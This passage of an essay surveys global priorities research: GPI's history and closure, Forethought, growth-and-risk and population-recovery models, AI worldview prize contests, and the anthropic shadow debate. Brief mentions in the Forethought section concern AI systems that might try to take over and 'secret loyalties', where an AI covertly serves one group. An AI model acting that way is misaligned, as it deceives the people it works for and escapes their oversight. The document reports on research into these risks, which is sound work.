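GPI was a larger and more academic venture. Michelle Hutchinson, who helped set it up, discussed the plans with 80,000 Hours (2017), including whether effective altruists needed to convince academics at all and whether being based at a university was worth the expense and administrative trouble.

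Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020) wrote in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* that effective altruists were already acting on many ideas that academics had hardly examined. Open Philanthropy alone had made about 1,000 grants worth more than $1.1 billion since 2012. They believed that effective altruists' way of setting priorities would not spread widely without a broad base of good research behind it. The institute opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of £2 million more from two private donors, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*.

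### The research agenda

Greaves and colleagues define global priorities research as work on the issues that arise in asking how to do the most good with limited resources. Philosophers can help by working out which outcomes are better, and economists by working out what a given amount of money can achieve.

GPI's main focus in 2020 was longtermism, which it chose because the idea seemed plausible, would have radical implications if true, and had received little academic attention. FHI had chosen its topics for similar reasons.

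Some of the wording also came from FHI. The contents page of the 2019 version (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019) lists a section on the "sign" of the value of humanity's continued existence, and the Global Priorities Institute promised on its home page to favour projects that "speak directly to the most crucial considerations". But in 2020 Greaves and colleagues listed Bostrom's 2014 talk under "existing informal discussion", apart from the academic literature. They also labelled questions by specialism, such as population ethics or discounting (giving future benefits less weight than present ones), so a young economist could see which colleagues might referee a paper on the subject.

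People in the field sometimes distinguish foundational from applied research. The EA Forum's *Global priorities research*, last edited in 2022, treats macrostrategy as the foundational part, which informs the choice between causes indirectly, while applied research compares the causes themselves. A foundational researcher might ask whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit should guide decisions, and an applied researcher might ask whether $10 million would do more good against malaria or against pandemics. GPI did mostly foundational work and left most comparisons of particular programmes to charities and funders. The distinction is not sharp, however, because the answer to a foundational question can settle an applied one.

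GPI's interests widened after the economist Eva Vivalt succeeded Greaves as director in 2023. Vivalt had collected the measured effects of mosquito nets, deworming drugs and cash transfers, hoping to identify the best programme for each purpose, and found that the results varied a lot. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, she reasoned that prediction must be even harder in areas with less evidence. She wanted more research on decisions under uncertainty, more work with data, and an expansion into psychology and AI.

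In November 2024 GPI published separate agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology. A commenter on *New Global Priorities Institute research agendas* objected that psychology might be 5–20% of what is needed to understand how societies decide about dangerous technologies, and that the rest would come from historians, political scientists and others. The commenter suspected that effective altruists had been late to work on AI governance because they undervalued those fields. A GPI psychologist replied that people's beliefs and values affect how institutions work. That is true, but it does not explain why the other fields were absent. FHI, by contrast, had been willing to hire lawyers and specialists in macrohistory.

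### What the academic form changed

Researchers at GPI usually asked narrower questions than Bostrom had. In a typical paper, they tested one premise of an argument under stated assumptions or addressed a question such as how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes. This makes mistakes easier to find, but few of the papers end with advice a donor could follow.

Peer review also took a long time. GPI first released Greaves and MacAskill's paper on strong longtermism in September 2019 and revised it in 2021, and the paper appeared in a peer-reviewed collection in 2025. MacAskill's case against the hinge of history hypothesis began as a forum post in 2019, and Mogensen's reply appeared in a journal in 2024. Such delays matter much more for questions about AI than for questions about infinite populations.

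The clearest benefit was internal criticism. David Thorstad wrote all three of his papers against the longtermist case while connected with the Global Priorities Institute. They appeared in *Ethics*, *Philosophy and Public Affairs* and the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, and the institute lists them among its own publications. It also lists his *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which disputes the claim that AI systems would rapidly improve themselves far beyond human intelligence. An academic philosopher can build a career on good objections to a well-known argument, and so has more reason to look for them than someone at an organization that exists to act on the argument.

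Outsiders found it harder to take part. When a reader of *Introducing GPI's new research agenda* asked where to send a counterargument, GPI welcomed replies anywhere but particularly encouraged academic publications. Encouraging publication is a sensible way to reach the mainstream, but a critic without a university post might give up during peer review.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) did more than FHI to train newcomers to a recognised profession. It ran 20 academic workshops, a summer fellowship, and a programme for future doctoral students in economics whose alumni went on to Stanford, MIT, the London School of Economics and similar places. By the *12th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2023), its organisers could assemble a panel of six research groups, with subjects ranging from law to wild animals.

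### Does faster growth make humanity safer?

One GPI paper examines whether economic growth is good or bad for the long-run future, a question Bostrom had left unanswered in his list of signposts. Leopold Aschenbrenner began the work in 2019 as a summer fellow at FHI and later continued it with Trammell.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up all technology equally could lower the total risk. They give the same two reasons as the growth model in *The Economics of p(doom)*: people pass through the dangerous stages sooner, and richer people spend more on safety. To state the first reason generally, suppose the yearly risk at technology level A is δ(A), and civilization spends t(A) years there. Adding up δ(A) × t(A) over all levels gives the cumulative risk, X, and the chance of surviving forever is e⁻ˣ. Faster growth shortens every t(A),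 so X falls. If the danger never fades enough for X to be finite, catastrophe is certain at any speed.

The second reason depends on how people value consumption. Suppose wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption, measured as a multiple of the level at which life is barely worth living. A person with twice that level has a wellbeing of ln 2, or about 0.7, and a person with 20 times that level has ln 20, or about 3. Giving up 1% of consumption lowers each person's wellbeing by about 0.01. But the richer person has more than four times as much wellbeing to lose by dying, and so should be willing to pay a larger share of income to avoid the same risk. Economists call the resulting rise and fall in risk a Kuznets curve.

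Neither reason is enough if haste is itself dangerous. Suppose a civilization must pass through one dangerous stage. Each year there adds 0.1% to the risk, and hurrying adds a further 10% divided by the number of years taken. (These figures are invented, and adding the risks is accurate enough when they are small.)

| Years taken | Risk from the time spent | Risk from haste | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
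| 100 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 10.1% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. A civilization growing more slowly than this could speed up and become both richer and safer, while one growing faster would have to choose between wealth and safety. Whether more growth is good therefore depends on which side of the safest rate we are on, and that is hard to measure.

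Critics of the early versions mostly attacked the Kuznets curve. In the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman pointed out that even rich countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals. Another commenter thought such a simple model should hardly change anyone's beliefs. The forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward* reports Thorstad's objection that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, when new technology is more plausible. He still considered the model the best argument that risk will soon fall.

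Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can raise the risk if policy fails badly enough. If Shulman is right about rivalry, such failures may be common. The argument about time spent at each level holds despite these objections, because it does not depend on how wisely people choose. It applies only to a general speed-up, so it is compatible with Bostrom's wish to slow particular dangerous technologies.

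### Would humanity recover from a smaller catastrophe?

Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars assumes that the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept his moral premises and test that assumption against economists' models of how many children people have.

They suppose that governments care only about people now alive and divide their safety budget sensibly between risks. The last dollar then does equal good for present people wherever it goes. For a risk i, let U be the share of present lives that survive and W the share of all present and future lives. A small donor who cares about everyone gets a benefit per dollar proportional to

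(Wᵢ − W₀) / (Uᵢ − U₀),

where the zeros mark the case without a catastrophe. In words, this is the percentage of lives lost in the long run divided by the percentage lost in the short run. For extinction it is 100/100 = 1. If a pandemic killed 10% of people and the population soon recovered, the ratio would be close to 0, and the donor should concentrate on extinction. If the population stayed 10% smaller for ever, the ratio would be 1, and preventing the pandemic would be an equally good use of money.

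The table applies three models to a disease that kills half of humanity but destroys no property.

| What determines family size | Long-run population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Half of what it would have been | 1 |
| Wages and wealth (the Barro-Becker model) | Less than half | Above 1 |
| Limited natural resources (the Malthusian model) | Fully recovers | Below 1 |

In the Barro-Becker model, survivors of a catastrophe earn more because workers are scarce. They can afford more children, but they also lose more income for each hour away from work. In Alexandrie and Eden's calculations, the second effect is stronger when more than about 13% of people die, and the survivors have so few children that the population loss grows. Alexandrie and Eden warn against reading much into the exact figures.

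Only the Malthusian model clearly predicts recovery. In that model, survivors have more land each, so they have larger families until the land is full again. It fits modern history badly, since birth rates have fallen as people have become richer. It could become relevant again if evolution favours people who want large families, or if AI-driven growth runs into limits on energy and land.

A war would also destroy buildings and machines. If it destroyed half of this capital along with half the people, each survivor would have as much capital as before. Wages, and therefore birth rates, would not change, and the population would remain half as large. In the Malthusian model, the same holds if half the natural resources are lost too.

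Alexandrie and Eden then reverse the reasoning. It costs about $5,000 to save a life with mosquito nets, and about $40,000 to give the survivor an average share of the world's capital, using money that people would otherwise have spent on consumption. At $45,000 a person, $100 adds 0.0022 of a person to a world of eight billion. If the increase is permanent and there would otherwise be 10²⁴ future lives, the gain is

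0.0022 × 10²⁴ / (8 × 10⁹) = 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives.

That is more than 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for preventing pandemics, but less than a third of their estimate for preventing an AI catastrophe, which is a trillion lives per $100.

Alexandrie and Eden do not recommend the scheme. The calculation assumes that people will keep choosing family sizes in the same way for as long as humanity lasts, which Alexandrie and Eden find questionable because future technology might allow cloning or digital minds. They wanted to show that other priorities may rival preventing extinction, and the example shows this if one accepts the model.

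The assumption about sensible governments is also doubtful. If governments neglect extinction risks so badly that a dollar spent on them saves five times as many present lives as a dollar spent on other risks, extinction remains the better cause unless another risk has a ratio above five. Vasco Grilo (2026) also points out in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that nobody can buy protection against only one size of disaster. Better pandemic defences, for example, make both mild and extreme pandemics less likely. Grilo concludes that this narrows the differences between causes but doesn't show which is best.

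### *Essays on Longtermism* and the end of GPI

The final version of Alexandrie and Eden's paper came out in August 2025 as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. Greaves, Jacob Barrett and Thorstad edited the book, which Oxford University Press made free to read. With an introduction and 30 chapters, it is the first peer-reviewed collection on longtermism. It includes Greaves and MacAskill's defence of strong longtermism, Ord's framework for comparing changes to humanity's path, and a chapter on falling birth rates. In a *Summary thread*, Shakked Noy introduced another chapter, on short-termism among academic economists, which he wrote with his father. Thorstad was longtermism's most persistent academic critic, and his role as an editor suggests that GPI had moved well away from advocacy.

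The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) had closed a few weeks earlier, at the end of July 2025, according to its website, which gives no reason. Vivalt had by then resigned for personal reasons, leaving Adam Bales as acting director. While discussing the 2024 agendas, she acknowledged that money was harder to find than before, but said GPI now ran its fellowship for doctoral students less often because it had taken up too much of the researchers' time, not because of funding. Open Philanthropy had also recommended two more grants, totalling £2,395,000, after its support in February 2023. Lack of money may have contributed to the closure, but there is no public evidence that it was the cause.

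There is also no sign that GPI had the kind of dispute that ended FHI. GPI used the same offices and belonged to the same faculty, and it kept hiring after FHI no longer could. Oxford's philosophers could evidently accommodate research on the far future when it took the form of postdoctoral posts and journal articles. Vivalt saw the spread of the research to other universities as a sign that the field had matured, and expected most of GPI's influence to come from those universities.

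### Bostrom's initiative and Forethought

Bostrom kept the word "macrostrategy" for his new organization, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which became a registered company in August 2023, eight months before FHI closed. Its company director, Toby Newberry, had written reports for GPI on asteroid detection and on how many lives the future might hold. According to *Media resources and contact information*, Bostrom has recently worked on the ethics of digital minds and is writing a book on an undisclosed subject. Little is public about the initiative's staff or budget, so it is hard to tell whether it is a research group or mainly supports Bostrom's own writing.

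Forethought is easier to follow. It grew out of the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which, as Effective Ventures described it, promoted academic work on how to use scarce resources to improve the world. Forethought is now a non-profit that studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sets out its likely topics for 2026:

- the character of AI systems, for example how they should respond when someone asks for help in seizing power
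- coups in which a small group uses AI to take control of a country
- what would make the future very good, and whether to leave some decisions to later generations
- deals with AI systems that might otherwise try to take over
- the governance of space

Most of these topics would have suited FHI. Like FHI, Forethought plans to pass some of them on. It wants to hand its work on weaknesses in military chains of command to better-placed organizations, while continuing to help AI companies guard against "secret loyalties", in which an AI system covertly serves one person or group.

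Forethought planned a 2026 budget of $4.1 million with about 13 staff, or $5.1 million with 16 if donors gave more. It asked for $3.9 million to fund the larger plan until June 2027. Coefficient Giving and the advisory group Longview Philanthropy both recommended Forethought to donors, but Good Ventures, Coefficient's main partner, judged it a poor fit with its own current preferences. Forethought therefore depends mostly on private donors who already share its outlook. These donors can fund unusual research quickly, but they are less likely than an academic funder to question its basic assumptions.

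Forethought publishes quickly. In roughly the first three months of 2026, it sent out 26 newsletter pieces, including a series on whether countries should build advanced AI jointly, several designs for AI tools that help people reason, and the summary of MacAskill and Assadi's case against Maxipok (Forethought 2026). Readers posted objections to that case in the forum's comments, whereas Mogensen's reply to MacAskill took years to reach a journal. But comments are voluntary, and writers can ignore objections that a journal's referees could insist they answer.

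### The return of "macrostrategy"

The EA Forum in 2022 defined macrostrategy as part of global priorities research. 80,000 Hours now uses "macrostrategy research" as the broader term, for work it says it used to call "global priorities research". It adds that nobody has settled on a single term and that many organizations doing the work call it something else. The change involves substance as well as naming, because 80,000 Hours most wants people to study the future of AI and thinks that serious macrostrategists can hardly avoid the subject. It estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research related to AI.

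The estimate depends on whom one counts. 80,000 Hours names Forethought as the clearest example. It also lists the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed forecasts of AI development; ACS Research, which studies how people might gradually lose influence to AI; and the Center on Long-Term Risk. Many of their staff work on macrostrategy only part of the time. Redwood Research, for instance, works mostly on keeping AI systems under control.

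80,000 Hours also takes nearly the opposite view of universities from GPI's founders. It guesses that academics and independent researchers are usually less effective than people in dedicated organizations, because they get less useful feedback and have fewer ways to influence decisions. This is plausible for someone advising an AI company on safeguards, but much less so for Alexandrie and Eden, whose argument depends on details of population economics that other economists are best able to check.

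GPI and Forethought kept different parts of FHI's approach. GPI kept the interest in foundations, such as cluelessness and the ethics of very large populations, and added peer review and a career path. It dropped most of the speculation about particular technologies, which had produced the nanotechnology ladder and the urn of inventions. Forethought kept that speculation, along with the freedom to change topics and the practice of handing them on to others. It works outside a university and has dropped most of FHI's interest in subjects unrelated to AI, such as the search for life on Mars.

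Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the area, has also cut back on general research. In 2025 it wound down a team that had worked on priorities among global catastrophic risks. The team's former leader explained that the specialists on each risk knew their fields and the people in them better, so the generalists had ended up helping with assorted projects and with methods for evaluating grants. Generalists are most useful where there are no specialists yet, as in AI safety when FHI took it up. Forethought is betting that digital rights and space governance are now in that position.

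## Whether the concept has worked in practice

People have been trying to use the idea of a crucial consideration for years, so there is some evidence about whether it works. If it does, people should be able to find crucial considerations by looking for them, recognize them before events settle the question, rely on them for more than a few years, and make better decisions as a result. Nobody appears to have measured any of this directly. The evidence consists mainly of a list of questions, two contests, one well-documented mistake and some claims about influence.

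### Can people find them on purpose?

The easiest way to search for crucial considerations is to list questions whose answers might be crucial. Michael Aird did this in *Crucial questions for longtermists* (2020), written for the research group Convergence Analysis. He sorted the questions by topic and broke large ones into smaller ones. For example, the best time to give money depends on how donors' influence over the future will change, which depends partly on whether other people will neglect longtermist causes. Aird included questions on which longtermists disagree in ways that affect their plans, and some that certain longtermists seemed not to have noticed. He took longtermism for granted and mostly left out moral questions, so the list omits some of Bostrom's candidates, such as the choice between total and average utilitarianism.

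The list still describes the debate well. It includes whether faster development raises existential risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner later modelled, and how valuable it is to improve the future in ways other than preventing catastrophe, which MacAskill and Assadi took up in 2026. But people were discussing both questions before 2015, so Aird collected them rather than discovered them. His questions about building the movement cover the pros and cons of including people who lack relevant skills or work on the issues only part-time. They don't cover the risk that a leading donor might turn out to be a fraud, which happened two years later.

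Aird also listed the question of how often people have discovered new risks and causes, and whether that rate is changing. An answer would help funders decide how much to spend on searching for more, but nobody seems to have counted them.

Ecologists' capture-recapture method could help estimate how many crucial considerations remain undiscovered. Suppose two groups search separately. One finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's 20, so its own 15 are probably about half of the total, which would be 30. Together the groups have found 25, so about five are still missing. For longtermists this estimate would be too low, because they read the same authors and tend to miss the same things.

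Two funders tried offering money for crucial considerations. One was the Future Fund, a grantmaker funded by FTX's founder, where Beckstead worked. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead and colleagues (2022) wrote that their focus on AI might be "a misguided sideshow", might not go far enough, or might be on the wrong aspects of the problem. They strongly suspected that at least one of these was true, and finding out would change how they spent hundreds of millions of dollars. They published three probabilities about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less, and offered prizes to anyone who could move those probabilities far enough.

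| Claim | Probability in 2022 | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If people develop AGI by 2070, losing control of it will cause an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| People will develop AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| People will develop AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

The fund also offered smaller prizes, including $200,000 for an analysis that became the standard critique of one of these estimates. A panel of superforecasters could recommend prizes for entrants the fund had wrongly passed over.

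Funders rarely say so precisely what would change their minds. The thresholds defined a "major change of direction" in numbers that outsiders could dispute. However, they covered only discoveries that would change the fund's probabilities. An entrant who showed that the fund was working on the wrong aspects of AI might have left all three probabilities unchanged, and could then have won only one of the smaller prizes.

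The contest never produced a result. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, less than two months after the announcement, and the fund's team resigned. Beckstead added a note that entrants were very unlikely to receive prizes.

Later that month, in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2022) promised a replacement contest, open to work posted since the launch of the Future Fund's prize. It opened in March 2023 and drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, listed six winners, who shared $225,000. One argued that AI systems have less than a 1% chance of turning out deceptive by default. Another argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI systems' abilities to suddenly outrun their good behaviour.

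Schukraft said the winning entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton". He also pointed out that Open Philanthropy has no single view on AI to change, because its staff disagree with each other. The announcement does not list which estimates changed, or any grant that did. The contest could still have been worth its cost. If a funder spends $100 million a year on AI and one of the 135 entries helps it spend that money 1% better, the gain is $1 million a year.

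Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its tournament on existential risk, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. The prize was more than any contest winner received, and it went to ordinary research that began before either contest existed.

Other searches for new ideas have had similarly modest results. *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research* (Daniel 2020) asked what the field had found since 2015 that was as important as longtermism itself, or as the claim that people are more likely than nature to cause human extinction. Tobias Baumann answered that nothing had met that standard, though many smaller insights and refinements had been valuable. He thought the work on patient giving might count as major but not as new, since Robin Hanson had written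 about the idea in 2011 and Benjamin Franklin had arguably put it into practice in 1790. *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find* later reported a "surprising dearth" of new ideas in *Essays on Longtermism* that could significantly change what people should do, based on a reading of at least part of every chapter.

A shortage of new ideas in one book may be good news for anyone acting on the older ones. If people have searched well and found little, there are probably fewer reversals to come. But academic editors select for careful argument more than for surprising advice, so the shortage is weak evidence that few new ideas remain.

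### Can people recognize them in advance?

The reaction to the winning essays suggests that even well-informed readers often disagree about which arguments matter. One of the two first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for an essay about interest rates. It argued that if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within a few decades, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates would be higher. Rates did not reflect this expectation, so either the markets were wrong or such AI was not coming soon.

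In the comments on Schukraft's announcement, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz stood by an earlier rebuttal and was confused that the judges had rated the essay so highly. Another reader thought it was obvious, without looking at interest rates, that markets did not expect such AI. A third replied that the beliefs of people with a lot of money at stake are at least some evidence. A fourth doubted the prediction, because excitement about AI might make people save more to invest, which would lower interest rates. Readers of the same finished essay therefore considered it mistaken, obvious or useful.

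They also disagreed about how a third-prize essay by Alex Bates, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, combined experts' probabilities. If one expert puts the risk of disaster at 1% and another at 50%, the plain average is 25.5%. Bates instead used the geometric mean of the odds. Here the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, which gives a risk of about 9%. Critics thought the plain average was the right figure, while a defender said that the geometric mean has the better record in forecasting. The defender thought the essay's real mistake was to treat the steps leading to disaster as independent.

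Schukraft warned that another panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. He also said the judges valued some entries for clearly stating a conclusion that they themselves rejected. Mowshowitz complained that this made the results hard to use, because nobody outside the panel knew which points had persuaded the judges.

Mowshowitz then set up a prediction market for each of the six winners on whether he would later think reviewing it had been a good use of his time. Macrostrategy needs a larger version of this test. Researchers could record which ideas they expect people to consider crucial in ten years, with a probability for each, and score these forecasts later. No such record seems to exist.

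Sandberg writes that many of FHI's topics once drew "sneers of derision" and became respectable some years later. That is a real achievement, although ideas can become respectable without being right. Without a record of all the topics proposed, people have to judge by the successes they remember. If researchers proposed 200 strange topics and ten became respectable, a list of the ten would look impressive, even though a funder who picked a topic at random would have had only a 5% chance of choosing one of them.

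### Do they last?

The idea of an anthropic shadow became respectable but later faced objections. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that people underestimate some natural dangers because certain disasters cannot appear in their own past. For example, if an asteroid 100 km across had hit the Earth in the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater.

They illustrated this with a volcanic eruption as large as that of Toba, in what is now Indonesia. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 have an eruption. Humans survive on 50 of those and on all 500 planets without an eruption, so only 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times what survivors would infer from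 their own history. This gap grows as the eruptions get deadlier.

If people should correct for survivorship bias, then asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars may be several times as dangerous as they look. The argument also weakens one of the main reasons for thinking that humanity is in more danger from people than from nature. Humans have survived natural hazards for about 200,000 years, but that record seems to prove little if survivors always find one like it.

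Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues against multiplying by 5.5. The figure would help someone who already knew the true chance of an eruption predict what survivors would find in their past, but scientists are trying to estimate that chance from what happened.

Suppose survivors look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. They want to compare two explanations, that the chance per period is 1/2 or that it is 1/11. The probability of exactly one eruption is

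11 × (1/2)¹¹ ≈ 0.5% if the chance is 1/2, and

(10/11)¹⁰ ≈ 39% if the chance is 1/11.

The survivors also had to live through that eruption, and their chance of doing so was 10% in either case. This divides both probabilities by ten, so the possibility of extinction doesn't change the comparison, and the evidence still favours 1/11 by about 72 to one.

The argument for correcting the observed rate leaves out the evidence that survival itself provides. A planet with frequent deadly eruptions would probably have lost its people long ago, so the fact that people are still alive suggests that such eruptions are rare. Once the survivors account for this, their history points to a somewhat higher rate than the one they observe. According to Thomas, the two effects cancel, so the observed rate is a good guide if the record is long enough.

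Thomas thinks misleading comparisons make the original argument attractive. In one, a woman whose net has six-inch holes learns little about small fish from catching only large ones, because the size of the holes usually has nothing to do with which fish are in the pond. The comparison misleads because being alive is related to how often deadly eruptions happen. Thomas also imagines a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. The Martian could estimate the rate of eruptions from Earth's history, as one estimates a coin's bias from repeated tosses. People on Earth have the same evidence and should reach the same answer.

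When Rose (2024) shared the paper on the EA Forum, he thought he was more than 80% likely to come to agree with it entirely. He noted that effective altruists often discussed anthropic shadow as though it were an established fact. Philip Trammell found the paper "remarkably clear and definitive" and admitted that people like himself can be quick to accept a reasonable-sounding position that thoughtful people have endorsed. The blogger Scott Alexander thought a weaker version of anthropic shadow might survive under unusual assumptions about which observers people should count themselves among. Trammell replied that nobody seemed to have argued for those assumptions, and that they would probably have even stranger implications than the usual ones.

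The objection had been available for two years in a June 2022 post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, which is listed in EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow*. Its author, tobycrisford, imagined a planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. People under a blue sky could argue, as survivors do, that their history understates the danger, but they would be wrong, because they could learn nothing about the danger from the colour that they could not learn from their history. Trammell had not known about this post. In April 2024, Sandberg still described anthropic shadow as an important potential bias that would distort estimates of many risks unless people corrected for it. This rebuttal came 12 years after the idea was introduced, and Thomas's came after 14.

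The mistake seems to have done little practical harm. It gave longtermists a reason to worry more about natural risks, but they kept working mainly on risks that people create. Thomas's argument strengthens the case for that focus. On one calculation he endorses, humanity's 200,000 years of survival support an annual natural extinction risk of one in 100 million about a million times more strongly than an annual risk of one in 14,000.

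Other ideas have lost some of their force. Thorstad argues that longtermists have confused the risk over a billion years with the risk in one century, and have ignored both later risks and the ways populations change. He thinks correcting all three mistakes could reduce the value of preventing existential catastrophes enough to threaten the case for prioritizing it. The challenge that Open Philanthropy rewarded in 2023 also looks weaker now, because the tournament's forecasters underestimated progress in AI.

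These cases show that critics do find mistakes, sometimes slowly. Nobody keeps a dated list of accepted considerations, so how often they turn out to be wrong is unknown. With such a list, a donor could roughly estimate the chance of future reversals instead of guessing.

### Do they improve decisions?

80,000 Hours says macrostrategy has a "track record of influence". It credits Shulman and Bostrom with putting the moral status of AI systems on the agenda, MacAskill and Ord with getting people to count future generations when they compare problems, and Ng with starting the study of wild animal welfare. It also says Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office after writing *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk. He contributed to a UN report that called for AI regulation and new international institutions to govern existential risks.

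These examples show that people listened, but not that they made better decisions. 80,000 Hours also says that, without such research, people probably would not be thinking about many of the problems it considers most pressing. But it chose those problems partly because macrostrategists' arguments persuaded it, so its agreement is not independent evidence that those arguments were right. It also has an interest in concluding that the research was useful, since it promotes macrostrategy as a career and helps people find jobs in it.

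Even so, 80,000 Hours itself gives the best counterexample in a footnote. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that overpopulation would soon cause mass famine. President Nixon set up a commission on population growth. India adopted policies that, in many states, required people to be sterilized before they could get water, electricity, ration cards, medical care or pay rises. China introduced its one-child policy. 80,000 Hours calls the fears "wildly overblown" and the measures unnecessary and often very harmful.

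Ehrlich's warning had the form of a crucial consideration. If famine was certain, medicine that kept more people alive could make it worse, and a policy that otherwise seemed cruel could seem kind. The book's share of the blame for the harm is hard to determine, because India's government had been promoting family planning since 1952 and 80,000 Hours cites no evidence of what would have happened without the book. But the case shows that an argument's influence is not a measure of its value, and that governments may respond drastically to a frightening forecast that turns out to be wrong.

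The population-control example also supports Bostrom's advice to avoid irrevocable actions. If a government pays for contraception that people want and the predicted famine never comes, it has wasted little and may have done some good, but it cannot undo a forced sterilization.

80,000 Hours makes a stronger case when it says that macrostrategists have widened the range of AI risks that people work on. Some people now try to prevent the use of AI to engineer pandemics, and others measure whether humans are losing influence to AI systems. 80,000 Hours considers this wider range "robustly valuable" because nobody knows which dangers will turn out to be real. This is convincing if each new risk attracts new money and people. If the budget is fixed, the benefit depends on whether the new risks deserve the money more than the old ones do.

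### Tools that look for reversals

Aird wanted someone to build models that let readers enter their own beliefs and see what followed. In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organization that compares causes, released a similar tool called the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model. Users choose their own assumptions, and the model runs many simulations to compare projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk.

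A simplified example shows how such a model can identify what a decision depends on. Suppose $1,000 would either give people 20 more years of healthy life or improve 10,000 years of hens' lives. Let w be the value of improving one hen's life for a year, as a fraction of the value of a healthy human year. The hens are the better choice if 10,000w is more than 20, which means w is above 0.002. A donor who thinks w could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.01 should therefore try to learn more about hens, while one who is sure it is at least 0.01 can fund the hens without further research.

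These tools test only the assumptions built into them. If a modeller in 2010 had wrongly multiplied the risk from supervolcanoes by 5.5, every user would have repeated the mistake, and varying the other inputs would not have revealed it. There also seems to be no study of whether people who use such models give money more wisely. A funder could begin one by asking reviewers of a randomly chosen half of its grant proposals to write down what would reverse their recommendation. It could then check whether reviewers changed their minds more often on those proposals, and whether independent experts agreed with the changes.

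AI systems might eventually do much of this work. 80,000 Hours hopes that AI tools for research and forecasting will make macrostrategy easier, but thinks it would be unwise to rely on them to automate the work soon, because AI's abilities develop unevenly. Forethought, for example, has published designs for AI reasoning tools, but such designs are not evidence of how well the tools work. No published test appears to measure whether AI systems can find crucial considerations.

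Anthropic shadow would make a good test of whether AI can find such mistakes. Researchers could show the 2010 paper to a model trained only on text from before June 2022, because a model trained on later text might repeat Thomas's criticism. They would also need to include sound papers, to see whether the model reports fatal flaws in those too. AI is likely to be most useful for this kind of error, which anyone can check with algebra once somebody has pointed it out. It is harder to check an AI system's opinion on whether faster economic growth will make humanity safer in the long run.

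The prospect of better tools is a reason to postpone some of the research. Suppose a question would take ten researchers a year to answer now, but only one researcher a year with better tools. Waiting would save nine researcher-years, unless someone has to make a decision that depends on the answer before the tools improve. 80,000 Hours thinks some people should start now anyway, because nobody knows which decisions will come first.
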